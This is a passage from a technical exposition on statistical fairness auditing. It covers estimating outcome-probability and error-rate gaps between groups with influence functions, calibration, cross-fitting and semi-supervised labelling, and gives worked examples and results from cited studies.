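This is the sample version of the identity that links the raw and outcome-probability gaps, with a product of residuals in place of κ.

Estimating the raw gap requires no fitted functions, so all of the difficulty lies in estimating E[κ(X)], the expected conditional covariance. Statisticians already know a good deal about how precisely it can be estimated.

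Any improvement on the one-step estimator needs an extra assumption. *Doubly-robust inference and optimality in structure-agnostic models with smoothness* (Bonvini, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024) studies the average outcome under a treatment, which also has a product remainder. It shows that if an analyst knows only the size of the errors in the two fitted functions, no estimator can guarantee a better rate than 1/√n plus the product of the errors.

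The usual extra assumption is smoothness. Roughly, a function has smoothness s if it has s bounded derivatives, and s can be a fraction. With d continuous features, the best possible estimate of such a function has error of order n^(−s/(2s+d)). If both D and π have smoothness s, the product of their errors is of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)), which shrinks faster than 1/√n only if s is greater than d/2. With ten continuous features, both functions would need smoothness greater than 5.

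Robins, Li and colleagues (2008), in *Higher order influence functions and minimax estimation of nonlinear functionals*, use the expected conditional covariance as their leading example. They call the smoothness that the ordinary estimator needs when there are many features "substantively implausible". They show that an estimator can achieve an error of order 1/√n whenever the average smoothness of the two regression functions is above d/4, where d is the number of features, provided that the distribution of the features is slightly smooth. Below d/4, no regular estimator can achieve this. With ten features, the average smoothness required falls from five derivatives to two and a half.

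### Estimating the remainder from pairs of people

The improvement comes from estimating C and removing it. For two different people with the same features x, the product of one person's group residual, G − π̂(x), and the other's outcome residual, Y − D̂(x), averages to (π(x) − π̂(x))(D(x) − D̂(x)), because their records are independent. This is the contribution of x to C. If both residuals came from the same person, the average would also include κ(x). Averaging the product over all pairs of different people with the same features estimates C. The small population has plenty of these pairs at each feature value. The average is about 0.01, and adding 0.01/0.25 = 0.04 to the estimate of 0.20 recovers the true gap.

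With continuous features, no two people match exactly, so the estimator compares them through k basis functions, such as polynomials. It can detect only the part of the errors that those functions describe. For errors of smoothness s, the part of C that it misses is of order k^(−2s/d). Using more basis functions reduces this bias but makes the average over pairs noisier. The noise stays of order 1/√n up to about k = n, where the bias is of order n^(−2s/d). This bias is smaller than 1/√n when s is greater than d/4.

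Averages over pairs of people also require an estimate of how the features are distributed. Corrections based on triples and larger sets reduce the error from this estimate. Statisticians call the functions behind all these corrections higher-order influence functions.

According to *Stabilized Higher-Order Influence Functions* (2026), higher-order estimators have had "very limited practical uptake". One reason is that the user has to choose the basis functions, their number and the order of the correction. In *Comment on "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" by Leo Breiman* (2021), Bonvini, Mishler and Kennedy said they knew of no way to choose the number of basis functions or the order from the data. The best choices depend on the smoothness of D and π, which the auditor doesn't know. Robins and colleagues point out that valid intervals can adapt only slightly to unknown smoothness.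 They suggest that analysts report a different interval for each smoothness assumption and let experts judge which is plausible. An institution that disputes an audit could then choose the assumption that suits it.

Most of the theory also concerns how fast errors shrink, and gives little indication of how large they are in a sample of a few thousand. Computation is another obstacle, because directly calculating a seventh-order term for 10,000 people would mean summing about 10^28 products. *On computing and the complexity of computing higher-order U-statistics, exactly* (2025) describes faster algorithms and an R package called HOIF, and reports timings for up to 10,000 records and seventh-order terms. The stabilised version from 2026 avoids sample splitting and is less erratic in finite samples. These advances make the methods easier to run, but an auditor still has to choose the settings.

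Newey and Robins published a simpler method for the expected conditional covariance in 2018. The auditor fits D̂ on one part of the data and π̂ on another, then averages the residual products over a third. The chance errors in the two fits are then independent, so they cancel on average in the product and only the systematic errors remain. It therefore helps to smooth less than usual, which makes the fits noisier but lowers their systematic errors. With suitable estimators, this method also needs an average smoothness of only d/4. However, cross-validation chooses the amount of smoothing that predicts best, which is too much for this purpose. Bonvini, Mishler and Kennedy describe finding the right amount from data as largely an open problem.

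### Calibrating both models

Calibration deals with a different weakness of the one-step estimator, the loss of valid intervals when one model is wrong or learns too slowly. van der Laan, Luedtke and Carone (2024), in *Doubly robust inference via calibration*, add a short adjustment between fitting the models and applying the correction. They outline a version for the expected conditional covariance, so it carries over to the outcome-probability gap:

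1. Fit D̂ and π̂ with cross-fitting, so that every person has held-out predictions from both.
2. Regress Y on D̂(X) over the whole sample with isotonic regression, which fits the best step function that never decreases. Replace each D̂(X) with its fitted value, D*(X).
3. Do the same for G and π̂(X) to get π*(X).
4. Compute the one-step estimate from D* and π*.
5. For the interval, draw new samples of records with replacement. Keep D̂ and π̂ as they are, and repeat steps 2 to 4 on each new sample. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error.

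After step 2, each value of D* is the average outcome among the people who received that value. The residuals Y − D* therefore add up to zero within each block of people who share a value, and they are uncorrelated in the sample with any function of D*.

Suppose that D̂ is accurate and π̂ is not. We can split the error in π* into a part that depends only on D* and a part that varies among people with the same D*. The first part no longer biases the estimate and adds only chance error, which the bootstrap in step 5 measures. The second part causes bias only if it is related to the errors in D* within a block. van der Laan and colleagues assume that this relationship weakens as D* approaches D, so that the remaining bias is at most of the order of the squared error in D*. The error in D* then only has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), even if π̂ converges slowly or is wrong. The same argument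 works with the roles of the models reversed, so the auditor doesn't need to know which model is accurate.

The gain can be large. If the two root-mean-square errors are 0.02 and 0.30, their product is 0.006, while the square of the smaller is 0.0004. Bonvini and colleagues reach the same rate with a different estimator and prove that no estimator can achieve a faster one under their smoothness conditions. Those conditions concern how the errors in one model vary with the true and fitted values of the other. They don't require D and π to be smooth in every feature, so they are much weaker when there are many features, but an auditor can't check them.

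The experiments that support calibration concern treatment effects. In one, with a sample size of 10,000, the probability of treatment was a rough function of up to 16 covariates. The standard estimator's coverage fell sharply as covariates were added, while the calibrated estimator's coverage stayed closer to 95%. In four benchmark settings with strong confounding, calibration raised coverage from 21–40% to 71–90%. But on a benchmark built from an infant health study, coverage fell from 58% to 55%. On two benchmarks built from job-training data, coverage rose, but so did the typical error of the estimate, which more than doubled in one of them.

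The gains should be smaller in an audit, because estimating the outcome-probability gap does not involve the enormous weights that treatment-effect estimators can produce on such benchmarks. The adjustment is still easy to make, since isotonic regression has no settings to tune and adds only a few lines of code.

When one model is wrong, the calibrated interval also has a weaker guarantee than usual. Its coverage approaches 95% for any fixed population as the sample grows, but at a given sample size it can be too low for some very similar populations. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the extra bias in those populations is at most proportional to the error of the wrong model, and they advise estimating both functions as well as possible.

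Calibration can't fix the estimate when both models are uninformative. If D̂ and π̂ are 0.5 for everyone in the small population, both are already calibrated, because half of the people have positive outcomes and half belong to group 1. The average product of residuals is 0.06, which removes 0.06/0.25 = 0.24 from the raw gap of 0.24, so the auditor reports no gap.

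## Variance, efficiency and the width of the intervals

When the remainder is negligible, the width of the interval depends on the variance of the efficient influence function and the number of records averaged. Writing out the variance shows which populations make the gap hard to estimate and which shortcuts validly narrow the interval.

### The parts of the variance

The influence function of the gap is the sum of the outcome term, α(X)(Y − D(X)), and the membership term, so its variance is the sum of the two terms' variances plus twice their covariance.

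At features x the squared residual averages D(x)(1 − D(x)), which gives the variance of the outcome term. The membership term has the variance of a fixed-rule gap, with D in place of h. The covariance depends on κ. At features x, moving a person from group 0 to group 1 changes the membership term by (D(x) − c)/(p_1 p_0), where c = p_0Ψ_1 + p_1Ψ_0, and the covariance of G with the residual is κ(x). Putting these together,

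Var(φ) = E[α(X)²D(X)(1 − D(X))] + Var(D | G=1)/p_1 + Var(D | G=0)/p_0 + 2E[α(X)κ(X)(D(X) − c)]/(p_1 p_0).

In the small population κ is zero, α² is 1.44 and D(1 − D) is 0.21 at both feature values, so the outcome term contributes 1.44 × 0.21 = 0.3024. D has variance 0.0256 within each group, so the membership term contributes 2 × 0.0256/0.5 = 0.1024. The efficiency bound is the sum of the two terms, 0.4048.

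With 2,000 records, the standard error of the efficient estimate is √(0.4048/2,000) = 0.014. An auditor who treated D as known would keep only 0.1024 of the variance and report a standard error of 0.007. A nominal 95% interval built from that standard error would contain the true gap about 68% of the time. The raw outcome gap has the same true value in this population, but the difference between the observed outcome rates has a standard error of √(0.9424/2,000) = 0.022.

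The cross term can be positive or negative. In the lending policy from the first section, with the advantaged group as group 1, α is 0.8 in the high-income neighbourhood and −0.8 in the low-income one. D is 0.73 and 0.27, and κ is −0.021 in both. The outcome term contributes 0.126, the membership term 0.178 and the cross term −0.031, for a total of 0.273. An extra advantaged applicant from the high-income neighbourhood raises the estimated gap through the membership term. But this applicant is less likely than their neighbours to get a loan, which lowers the estimate through the outcome term, so the two effects partly cancel. An auditor doesn't need to compute the parts separately, because the sample variance of the influence values includes all of them.

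### What conditional independence is worth

If group and outcome are independent given the features, κ is zero everywhere, so the raw gap equals the outcome-probability gap by the identity in the first section. An auditor who knows this in advance can estimate the raw gap with a variance of 0.4048 instead of 0.9424.

To prove it, subtract the influence function of the outcome-probability gap from that of the raw gap. When κ is zero the group means agree, and the difference simplifies to

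(G − π(X))(Y − D(X))/(p_1 p_0).

Under independence, the probability of a record is the product of the probability of x, the probability of g given x and the probability of y given x. A path through such populations can change each factor but can't make G and Y dependent given x. Its score is therefore the sum of a function of x, a function of x and g, and a function of x and y, where the last two average to zero at each x. The product above is uncorrelated with every such score, because each term of the score involves at most one of g and y, and the product's factor in the other variable averages to zero at fixed x. The function φ is a score of this kind, since its outcome term involves only x and y and its membership term only x and g. Projecting onto these scores therefore removes the product and leaves φ, which is the efficient influence function of the raw gap in the restricted model.

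The product is also uncorrelated with φ, so the variances add. The saving is

E[π(X)(1 − π(X))D(X)(1 − D(X))]/(p_1 p_0)²,

which is 0.16 × 0.21/0.0625 = 0.5376 in the small population, and 0.4048 + 0.5376 = 0.9424.

Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, prove a more general result for clinical trials, with treatment in place of group and an early measurement, called a surrogate, in place of the features. They assume that treatment carries no further information about the final outcome once we know the surrogate and the patient's starting characteristics. Without those starting characteristics, their formula for the saving is the one above.

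The reduction in variance depends on how well the features predict group membership. Here the chance variation in outcomes is 0.21/0.25 = 0.84. The features explain 36% of the variance of G, so 36% of 0.84, or 0.3024, stays in the outcome term, and independence removes the other 64%. If features almost determine group, as the category "Husband" does in the Adult-Income data, independence removes little. Liu and colleagues add that the reduction can also be smaller when features predict the outcome very well, because less chance variation remains.

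### What it costs when independence fails

If independence fails, the one-step estimator still converges to the outcome-probability gap, which is the wrong target for an auditor who wants the raw gap. An average κ of 0.02 shifts the estimate by 0.02/0.25 = 0.08. This shift is a third of the true gap in the small population and more than five standard errors at 2,000 records. An average κ that large would require a difference of 12.5 percentage points between the outcome rates of people in different groups with the same features.

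Much smaller differences cancel the benefit. At 2,000 records, the restricted estimate and the simple difference in rates have the same mean squared error when the shift is about 0.016, which corresponds to a difference of 2.6 points at the same features. Even at that shift, the restricted estimator's 95% interval would contain the raw gap only about 79% of the time. With 100,000 records, the mean squared errors are equal at a difference of about 0.4 points.

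Testing for independence first doesn't solve the problem. The test relies on an estimate of the shift, which has a standard error of √(0.5376/2,000) = 0.016, so a 5% test would miss a shift of 0.032 half the time. An interval with that much bias would cover the raw gap only about 38% of the time. Passing the test barely changes this figure, since the errors in the test and in the estimate are nearly uncorrelated.

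Liu and colleagues found that the independence assumption shifted the estimate substantially in ACTG 175, a trial that compared HIV treatments in 2,139 patients. They used the CD4 count (a measure of immune cells) at week 20 as the surrogate for the count at week 96. Without the assumption, they estimated that the newer treatments raised the week-96 count by 62.1 cells, with a standard error of 9.2. With it, the estimate was 31.5 and the standard error 3.9. The two intervals, 44 to 80 and 24 to 39, don't overlap. Liu and colleagues' bias formula, which for an audit reduces to −E[κ]/(p_1 p_0), gives a predicted shift of −31.2 cells, close to the observed −30.6.

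A proposed compromise averages the restricted and unrestricted estimates, with a weight that minimises the estimated mean squared error. In the trial, the restricted estimate received a weight of 8%, and the resulting interval, 43.6 to 82.0, was slightly wider than the unrestricted one. In simulations with 1,000 records, coverage dropped below the nominal level when independence failed moderately, because the data were insufficient to distinguish the two estimates. This undercoverage disappeared at 20,000 records.

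Assuming independence given the features is also a problem in an audit, because it means that the process treats people with identical files alike, whatever their group. An institution would have to assume this to get a narrow interval for its raw gap, but whether it holds is often in dispute.

### How many records count

If an auditor fits the models on 60% of the records and averages influence values over the other 40%, the estimator attains the efficiency bound only for that 40%. Its variance is Var(φ)/(0.4n), which is 2.5 times the full-sample bound, so its standard error is 1.58 times as large. The table shows the effect in the small population.

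| Estimate | Variance times n | Standard error, n = 2,000 | Records needed for a margin of ±0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-probability gap, D known | 0.1024 | 0.007 | 980 |
| Outcome-probability gap, cross-fitted | 0.4048 | 0.014 | 3,900 |
| Raw outcome gap, difference in rates | 0.9424 | 0.022 | 9,100 |
| Outcome-probability gap, 60/40 split | 1.0120 | 0.022 | 9,700 |

With a single split, the auditor does slightly worse than someone who compares the observed rates without fitting any models. The two analyses estimate the same quantity here only because κ is zero.

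Cross-fitting recovers the precision lost to sample splitting because it uses every record for evaluation. The recovery is complete in the limit, even though the fitted models in different folds share most of their training data, because the leading error in each fold is the average of the true influence values of that fold's own records, which doesn't depend on the training data. The folds' leading errors are therefore independent, and together they average over all n records. Velez (2024), in *Debiased Machine Learning with Many Cross-Fitting Folds*, describes the known result that the cross-fitted estimator has the same limiting distribution as one that uses the true nuisance functions and the whole sample.

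Velez also compares averaging the folds' separate estimates with pooling their held-out predictions. The two are equivalent in large samples if the number of folds is fixed. If the number grows like √n, averaging can leave a bias as large as the standard error. In one simulation of a treatment effect with 30 folds, the 95% intervals from averaging covered the true effect less than 87% of the time, while those from pooling kept their coverage.

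The problem is milder for the group gap. Each fold's estimate divides by a random group count, which creates a bias proportional to κ and inversely proportional to the fold size. With equal groups, an average κ of 0.02, 2,000 records and 30 folds, the bias is about 0.001, compared with a standard error of 0.014. Pooling is still the safer default and has no drawback.

The best number of folds is less clear. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) reports lower standard errors with five folds than with two for every method in one application, but notes that this pattern doesn't hold generally. Velez finds that for certain smooth learners, extra folds reduce small-sample bias and mean squared error, with diminishing returns.

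### Retraining the model many times

Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker ran the retraining simulation from the first section in two more settings, with true gaps of about 0.05 and 0.14. The one-step intervals covered the population gap more often than the fixed-model intervals in every configuration.

The fixed-model intervals can get worse as the evaluation sample grows because they allow for evaluation error but not for variation between training sets. In the setting with no true gap, the fitted model's own gap has a variance across training sets of about 0.283/m, the outcome term divided by the number of training records m. Evaluating the model on n people adds about 0.214/n, the membership term divided by n. With 500 training records, the variance formula predicts that the interval contains the true gap of zero about 87% of the time when n is 250, 70% when n is 1,000 and 43% when n is 4,000.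 At n = 4,000, an auditor would report a nonexistent disparity in more than half of audits, and the false-alarm rate would rise further with more evaluation data.

The one-step estimator uses the evaluation outcomes to correct the model, so the remaining training error shrinks as n grows, though it still depends on m. With m = 100 training records and n = 4,000 evaluation records, this error has a standard deviation of about 0.014, more than the interval's standard error of 0.011, so the one-step interval is also too narrow. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker likewise note that both sample sizes matter.

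Honest confidence intervals make small gaps harder to detect. With 1,000 evaluation records, the standard error is about 0.022, so an audit would detect a gap of 0.05 only a little more than half the time.

A firm can also exploit the variation between training runs. Hays and colleagues study firms that retrain repeatedly and keep an accurate model with a small disparity. In their experiments on credit and housing data, after about 60 models the expected gain from training one more was hundredths of a percent. An audit of the chosen model on fresh data is still valid for that model, but because the firm picked the model for its small disparity, the audit result is a poor guide to the disparity in the population or in next year's model.

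### Two real datasets

Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker estimated the outcome-probability gap in two standard benchmarks. In Adult-Income, they compared men's and women's probabilities of having an income above $50,000. In the Law School data, they compared white and non-white students' probabilities of passing the bar exam. Both analyses used a 60/40 split and an ensemble of six kinds of learner.

| Dataset | Evaluation records | One-step gap (95% interval) | Fixed-model gap (95% interval) |
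|---|---|---|---|
| Adult-Income | 19,813 | 0.180 (0.170 to 0.191) | 0.178 (0.170 to 0.185) |
| Law School | 8,320 | 0.192 (0.172 to 0.212) | 0.194 (0.179 to 0.208) |

The estimates hardly differ, which suggests that the ensembles already predicted well on average. The one-step intervals are about 1.4 times as wide as the fixed-model intervals in both datasets, so uncertainty about D roughly doubles the variance. Neither interval comes near zero, so the choice between them matters only when the question is how large the gap is. If a regulator tolerated gaps of up to 0.19 in Adult-Income, the fixed-model interval would be enough to show compliance, but the one-step interval would not.

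Cross-fitting would shrink the margins from about ±0.010 to ±0.007 in Adult-Income and from ±0.020 to ±0.013 in Law School, assuming the influence values are equally variable across the full data.

The same analysis gives a rough idea of whether the independence assumption would be safe. The estimated conditional mutual information between group and outcome is 0.0008 in Adult-Income, with an interval of 0.0003 to 0.0014, and 0.0001 in Law School, with an interval that includes zero. Even values this small are compatible with a large shift. By Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far apart two distributions can be for a given information value I, the average κ can be as large as √(I/8). For 0.0008 this is 0.01, which allows the raw and outcome-probability gaps to differ by 0.04 or more, about seven standard errors, though the true difference may be much smaller.

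### Variance that does not belong in the audit

An auditor can also make the opposite mistake of adding variance that the target doesn't have. Huang and Hooker found this mistake in a common test for insurance prices. They used quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers in 923 zip codes for one standard driver, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit and no accidents. Each insurer's pricing rule is fixed, so the prices contain no noise.

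The test checks whether a rating variable acts as a proxy for race. For each insurer, the auditor regresses the log price on local claims costs and a Chicago indicator, then repeats the regression with an added indicator for zip codes where most residents are not white. If the coefficient on claims costs shifts, claims costs were acting as a proxy for race. The usual standard error of the shift adds the variances of the two coefficients, as if they came from separate samples. But both regressions use the same prices in the same places, so most of their errors are shared and cancel in the difference. Huang and Hooker subtract the shared part. Their standard errors are 92% smaller on average, and the shift becomes significant for all 34 insurers instead of none. For 16 of them, the coefficient also changes by more than the paper's 10% threshold.

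The direction of the standard error correction is convincing, but its size is doubtful. By regression algebra, the shift equals the coefficient on the race indicator times a factor that doesn't involve prices. This factor is the slope on claims costs when the race indicator is regressed on claims costs and the Chicago indicator. The published figures fit this, since dividing the shift by the race coefficient gives about 0.092 for each of the six insurers listed in the main results. We therefore can't normally know the shift more precisely, in relative terms, than the race coefficient. For Farmers Automobile, the race coefficient is 0.294 with a standard error of 0.040, a ratio of 7.4, yet the reported ratio of the shift to its standard error is 12.6. Unless the errors in the two factors largely cancel, the corrected standard error is too small. One possible reason is that the correction uses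 covariances of the prices themselves, while Huang and Hooker's formula for a single regression uses the residuals. Because the 0.092 is the same for every insurer, the 34 significant results also share a source of error and aren't separate pieces of evidence.

The textbook standard error can also be wrong for a single regression, because it assumes that whatever the regression leaves unexplained is random noise of constant size. For a fixed pricing rule, the unexplained part is the rule's departure from a straight line, which can be larger in some kinds of zip code than in others. When Huang and Hooker used a formula that allows for this, the standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the original. For 14 insurers they changed by more than 15%, some up and some down, so widening every interval by the same factor would not fix the problem.

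The price gaps were large enough that this made no difference to their significance. After controlling for claims costs and Chicago, quotes in majority-minority zip codes were 9% to 43% higher, or $34 to $158 a year. All 34 insurers failed the audit, which required both a price ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 and a gap below 5% of the average premium. Half of them had intervals entirely inside the ratio limits and failed only the 5% rule, so for these 17 insurers the choice of tolerance mattered more than the choice of standard error. The audit used only two control variables and one driver profile, and the industry disputes that the claims-cost figures reflect each insurer's risks.

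## Gaps in error rates and audits with few labelled outcomes

A lending rule can select two groups at the same rate and still reject far more creditworthy people in one of them. Auditors therefore also compare error rates, which depend on outcomes as well as decisions. Each error rate averages over only some members of a group, so its estimate is usually less precise than that of a selection rate, and it is even less precise if the auditor knows the outcomes of only a few people.

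### Changing the conditioning event

For a fixed rule h, the true positive rate in group g is the share of people with positive outcomes whom the rule selects, E[h(X) | Y=1, G=g]. Equal opportunity holds when this rate is the same in both groups. The false positive rate is the share of people with negative outcomes whom the rule selects. The positive predictive value is the share of selected people who have positive outcomes.

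All three are averages of some quantity Z among the people in an event A. The derivation for the selection rate used only the fact that G is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, so it works for any event with positive probability. Put the indicator 1_A in place of G, and the influence function of E[Z | A] is

1_A · (Z − E[Z | A]) / P(A), with variance Var(Z | A)/P(A).

| Rate in group g | Event A | Z | Influence function |
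|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, TPR_g | Y=1 and G=g | h(X) | 1_A(h(X) − TPR_g)/P(Y=1, G=g) |
| False positive rate, FPR_g | Y=0 and G=g | h(X) | 1_A(h(X) − FPR_g)/P(Y=0, G=g) |
| Positive predictive value, PPV_g | h(X)=1 and G=g | Y | 1_A(Y − PPV_g)/P(h(X)=1, G=g) |

As with the selection gap, the efficient influence function of each gap is group 1's influence function minus group 0's, and its variance is the sum of the two groups' variances. Dividing by P(A) makes error rates harder to estimate precisely. If a quarter of a group has positive outcomes, its estimated true positive rate has four times the variance of an estimated selection rate with the same value.

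Suppose a quarter of each group in the audit of 1,000 people has positive outcomes, or 50 people in group 1 and 200 in group 0. The rule selects 30 of the 50 and 140 of the 200. The selection rates of 40% and 50% then determine the other counts.

| Rate | Group 1 | Group 0 | Gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 80 of 200 (0.40) | 400 of 800 (0.50) | −0.10 | 0.039 | −0.18 to −0.02 |
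| True positive | 30 of 50 (0.60) | 140 of 200 (0.70) | −0.10 | 0.076 | −0.25 to 0.05 |
| False positive | 50 of 150 (0.33) | 260 of 600 (0.43) | −0.10 | 0.043 | −0.19 to −0.01 |
| Positive predictive value | 30 of 80 (0.375) | 140 of 400 (0.35) | 0.025 | 0.059 | −0.09 to 0.14 |

The gap in true positive rates is as large as the selection gap, but its interval includes zero. The 50 people with positive outcomes in group 1 account for 82% of the estimate's variance. An auditor would need about 3,900 people to estimate this gap as precisely as the selection gap.

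Separation requires both the true positive gap and the false positive gap to be zero. The two estimates come from different people, so their errors are uncorrelated in large samples and an auditor can test both gaps together. The test statistic is found by dividing each gap by its standard error, squaring the results and adding them. Here the sum is 7.0, and under separation it would exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time. The audit therefore gives moderate evidence against separation, even though the true positive gap alone is inconclusive.

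### Equal opportunity when the outcome probability is unknown

When there is no fixed rule, the matching estimand replaces h with the true outcome probability:

E[D(X) | Y=1, G=1] − E[D(X) | Y=1, G=0].

It compares how promising the successful members of each group looked from their features. Write q_1 for P(Y=1, G=1) and ρ_1(x) for P(Y=1, G=1 | X=x), the share of people with features x who both belong to group 1 and have a positive outcome. The group 1 mean Ψ_1 is a ratio with numerator E[Y·G·D(X)] and denominator q_1. The derivation for the outcome-probability gap carries over, except that the share of people at features x who count towards the average is now ρ_1(x) and not π(x). The influence function is

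φ_1(x, g, y) = [ρ_1(x)(y − D(x)) + y·g·(D(x) − Ψ_1)] / q_1.

People with negative outcomes are outside the conditioning event, but they still affect the estimate through the outcome term because they help determine D.

In the small population, ρ_1 is 0.56 at X = 1 and 0.06 at X = 0, and q_1 is 0.31. The average of D among people with positive outcomes is 0.205/0.31 = 0.66 in group 1 and 0.085/0.19 = 0.45 in group 0, a gap of 0.21. Outcomes depend on the features in the same way in both groups, but even perfectly accurate scores would be much lower for people with positive outcomes in group 0, because fewer of them have the favourable feature value.

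Conditioning on a positive outcome can narrow the interval. In this population, the efficiency bound is 0.357 for the gap conditional on a positive outcome, compared with 0.405 for the outcome-probability gap. The membership term more than doubles, from 0.102 to 0.241, but the outcome term falls from 0.302 to 0.240 and the two terms become negatively correlated.

The one-step estimator for group 1 adds up ρ̂_1(X)(Y − D̂(X)) + Y·G·D̂(X) over the evaluation sample and divides by the number of group 1 members with positive outcomes. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker show that its remainder is again a product, −E[(ρ̂_1 − ρ_1)(D̂ − D)]/q_1, but this gives less protection than the product for the outcome-probability gap. The estimate of the gap is consistent if D̂ is accurate, even when the joint probabilities are wrong. It is also consistent if the joint probabilities for both groups are right, but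 this rarely helps in practice because they add up to D, so an auditor who has both right already has D right.

Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker also estimate this gap in the Adult-Income and Law School data, for the same groups as before.

| Dataset | One-step gap (95% interval) | Fixed-model gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult-Income | 0.072 (0.039 to 0.105) | 0.101 (0.074 to 0.129) |
| Law School | 0.135 (0.120 to 0.150) | 0.127 (0.113 to 0.141) |

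The correction matters more here than for the outcome-probability gap. In Adult-Income, it lowers the estimate by more than a quarter, to just below the fixed-model interval. The margin also widens, from ±0.010 for the outcome-probability gap to ±0.033. In Law School, the margin shrinks from ±0.020 to ±0.015, so conditioning on success made the gap easier to estimate, as in the small population. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker attribute the difference between the datasets to Adult-Income's smaller share of positive outcomes, since fewer people earn over $50,000 than pass the bar.

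### The influence function when outcomes are missing

Decisions and group labels are often recorded for everyone, but outcomes take work to establish. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, note that labelling one hospital discharge summary can take ten minutes, and that several clinicians often have to agree. An audit may therefore have outcomes for a few hundred people and the other data for tens of thousands.

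Let L be 1 if the auditor knows a person's outcome and 0 otherwise, and let e(x, g) be the probability that L = 1 for someone with features x in group g. Outcomes are missing at random if L is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same features and group. The probability e(x, g) must also be positive for everyone. A lender that learns about repayment only from approved applicants fails this second condition, since L can't be 1 for rejected applicants.

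Start with φ, the influence function for complete records, and write φ̄(x, g) for its average over the outcomes of people with features x in group g. This average is the predicted influence value. The efficient influence function with missing labels is

φ_L = φ̄(X, G) + (L/e(X, G)) · (φ(X, G, Y) − φ̄(X, G)).

An unlabelled person contributes only the predicted value. A labelled person also contributes the prediction error, multiplied by 1/e to represent similar people without labels.

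To prove the formula, take any path through populations of complete records and split its score into a part s_1 that depends on x and g, and a part s_2 for the outcome that averages to zero at each x and g. The slope of the estimand is then

E[φ·(s_1 + s_2)] = E[φ̄·s_1] + E[(φ − φ̄)·s_2].

The auditor sees outcomes only when L is 1, so the score of the observed data is s_1 + L·s_2 plus a part for the labelling process. When φ_L is multiplied by this score and averaged, the predicted value contributes E[φ̄·s_1]. The weighted error contributes E[(L/e)(φ − φ̄)·s_2], which equals E[(φ − φ̄)·s_2] because L averages to e. The remaining products average to zero, so φ_L gives the correct slope along every path. The missing-at-random condition does not restrict the distribution of the observed data, so φ_L is the only influence function and therefore the efficient one.

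*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, gives the formula for a plain average. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) gives the version for any influence function.

The two parts of φ_L are uncorrelated, so their variances add. If every person has the same chance of a label, n_L people have labels and n is the total, the variance of the estimate is about

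E[Var(φ | X, G)]/n_L + Var(φ̄)/n.

Unlabelled records reduce only the second term, the variation that features and group explain. The unexplained variation shrinks only as the number of labelled people grows. For the outcome-probability gap in the small population, the outcome term is unexplained and the membership term is explained, so the variance is 0.3024/n_L + 0.1024/n, with n_L labelled records out of n in total. With 2,000 labels, adding 18,000 unlabelled records reduces the standard error only from 0.0142 to 0.0125.

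### Using the formula in an audit

For error rates the calculation reduces to replacing each outcome with a corrected label. Let D_g(x) be the outcome probability at features x within group g, and fit it by cross-fitting on the labelled people. The corrected label is

D̂_G(X) + (L/e)·(Y − D̂_G(X)).

If the predicted probability of a positive outcome is 0.3 and one person in ten is labelled, an unlabelled person counts as 0.3, a labelled person with a positive outcome as 7.3 and a labelled person with a negative outcome as −2.7. These values average to the true outcome rate, even though some lie outside the range 0 to 1. The auditor substitutes them for the outcomes in the usual formula for each rate and in the influence functions in the first table, then computes the standard error as if every outcome were known.

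The error from using fitted functions is again a product, here of the errors in D̂_g and the labelling probability. An auditor who chose at random whom to label knows this probability exactly, so the product is zero however bad the predictions are. Poor predictions then reduce precision but don't cause bias. If the auditor has to estimate the labelling probability, for example because patients in richer areas attend more appointments, the errors in both fits matter again. If people with positive outcomes are more likely to be labelled than otherwise similar people with negative outcomes, outcomes are not missing at random and the correction fails.

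Suppose the 1,000 people in the audit come from a pool of 10,000 with the same rates, and the auditor knows everyone's group and decision. The decision is a weak predictor of the outcome; in group 1, 37.5% of selected people and 16.7% of rejected people have positive outcomes. The table gives the standard error of the true positive gap for different uses of the same labelling budget.

| Whose outcomes the auditor learns | Labelled people only | With everyone's decisions |
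|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at random | 0.076 | 0.068 |
| 500 people from each group | 0.060 | 0.054 |
| All 10,000 people | 0.024 | 0.024 |

The choice of whom to label matters more here than the extra records. An equal split with no modelling is more precise than a random sample with the correction. The ideal design labels each person with probability proportional to the standard deviation of φ given their features and group. Here it would put about 520 of the 1,000 labels in group 1 and reach 0.053, so the equal split is close to ideal.

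With random labels, the interval would exclude zero only if the records explained more than about 62% of the variance of φ. The decision alone explains 24%. An auditor with more detailed records could explain more, but would need a good predictor of the outcome.

### Imputing outcomes from a small labelled sample

Gao and Gronsbell developed a version of this estimator for fairness audits, which the journal *Biometrics* published in 2026. They call it Infairness. It assumes that the labelled people are a simple random sample and that unlabelled records vastly outnumber them. For the true positive gap, it works as follows:

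1. Within each group, fit a logistic regression of the outcome on the audited model's score, its yes-or-no decision, flexible functions of the score, and any extra variables such as age.
2. Predict the outcome of every unlabelled person in the group.
3. Add up the predictions for selected people and divide by the sum of the predictions for everyone in the group.
4. Subtract one group's result from the other's, and compute the standard error from the labelled people's influence values, using predictions from models fitted without them.

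Step 3 omits the residual correction because it would be zero. The regression includes an intercept and the decision, so the labelled residuals sum to zero, both overall and among selected people, apart from the effect of a small penalty that stabilises the fit. Targeted maximum likelihood relies on the same property. The estimate stays consistent even if the regression has the wrong form.

The guarantee on precision is weaker. Gao and Gronsbell prove that their estimator has a smaller variance than one based on labelled people alone if the regression is correct. If the regression is wrong, they expect a smaller variance when the fit is close but can't guarantee it.

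Their simulations tested this with 1,000 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled records, repeated 10,000 times. The regression was misspecified under both ways of generating outcomes. The method using extra variables still reduced the mean squared error of the true positive gap by 52% on average, the false positive gap by 45% and the gap in positive predictive value by 17%. Interval coverage was close to the nominal level. An earlier method by Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, which imputes outcomes from a recalibrated score without this protection, was badly biased in one of the two settings.

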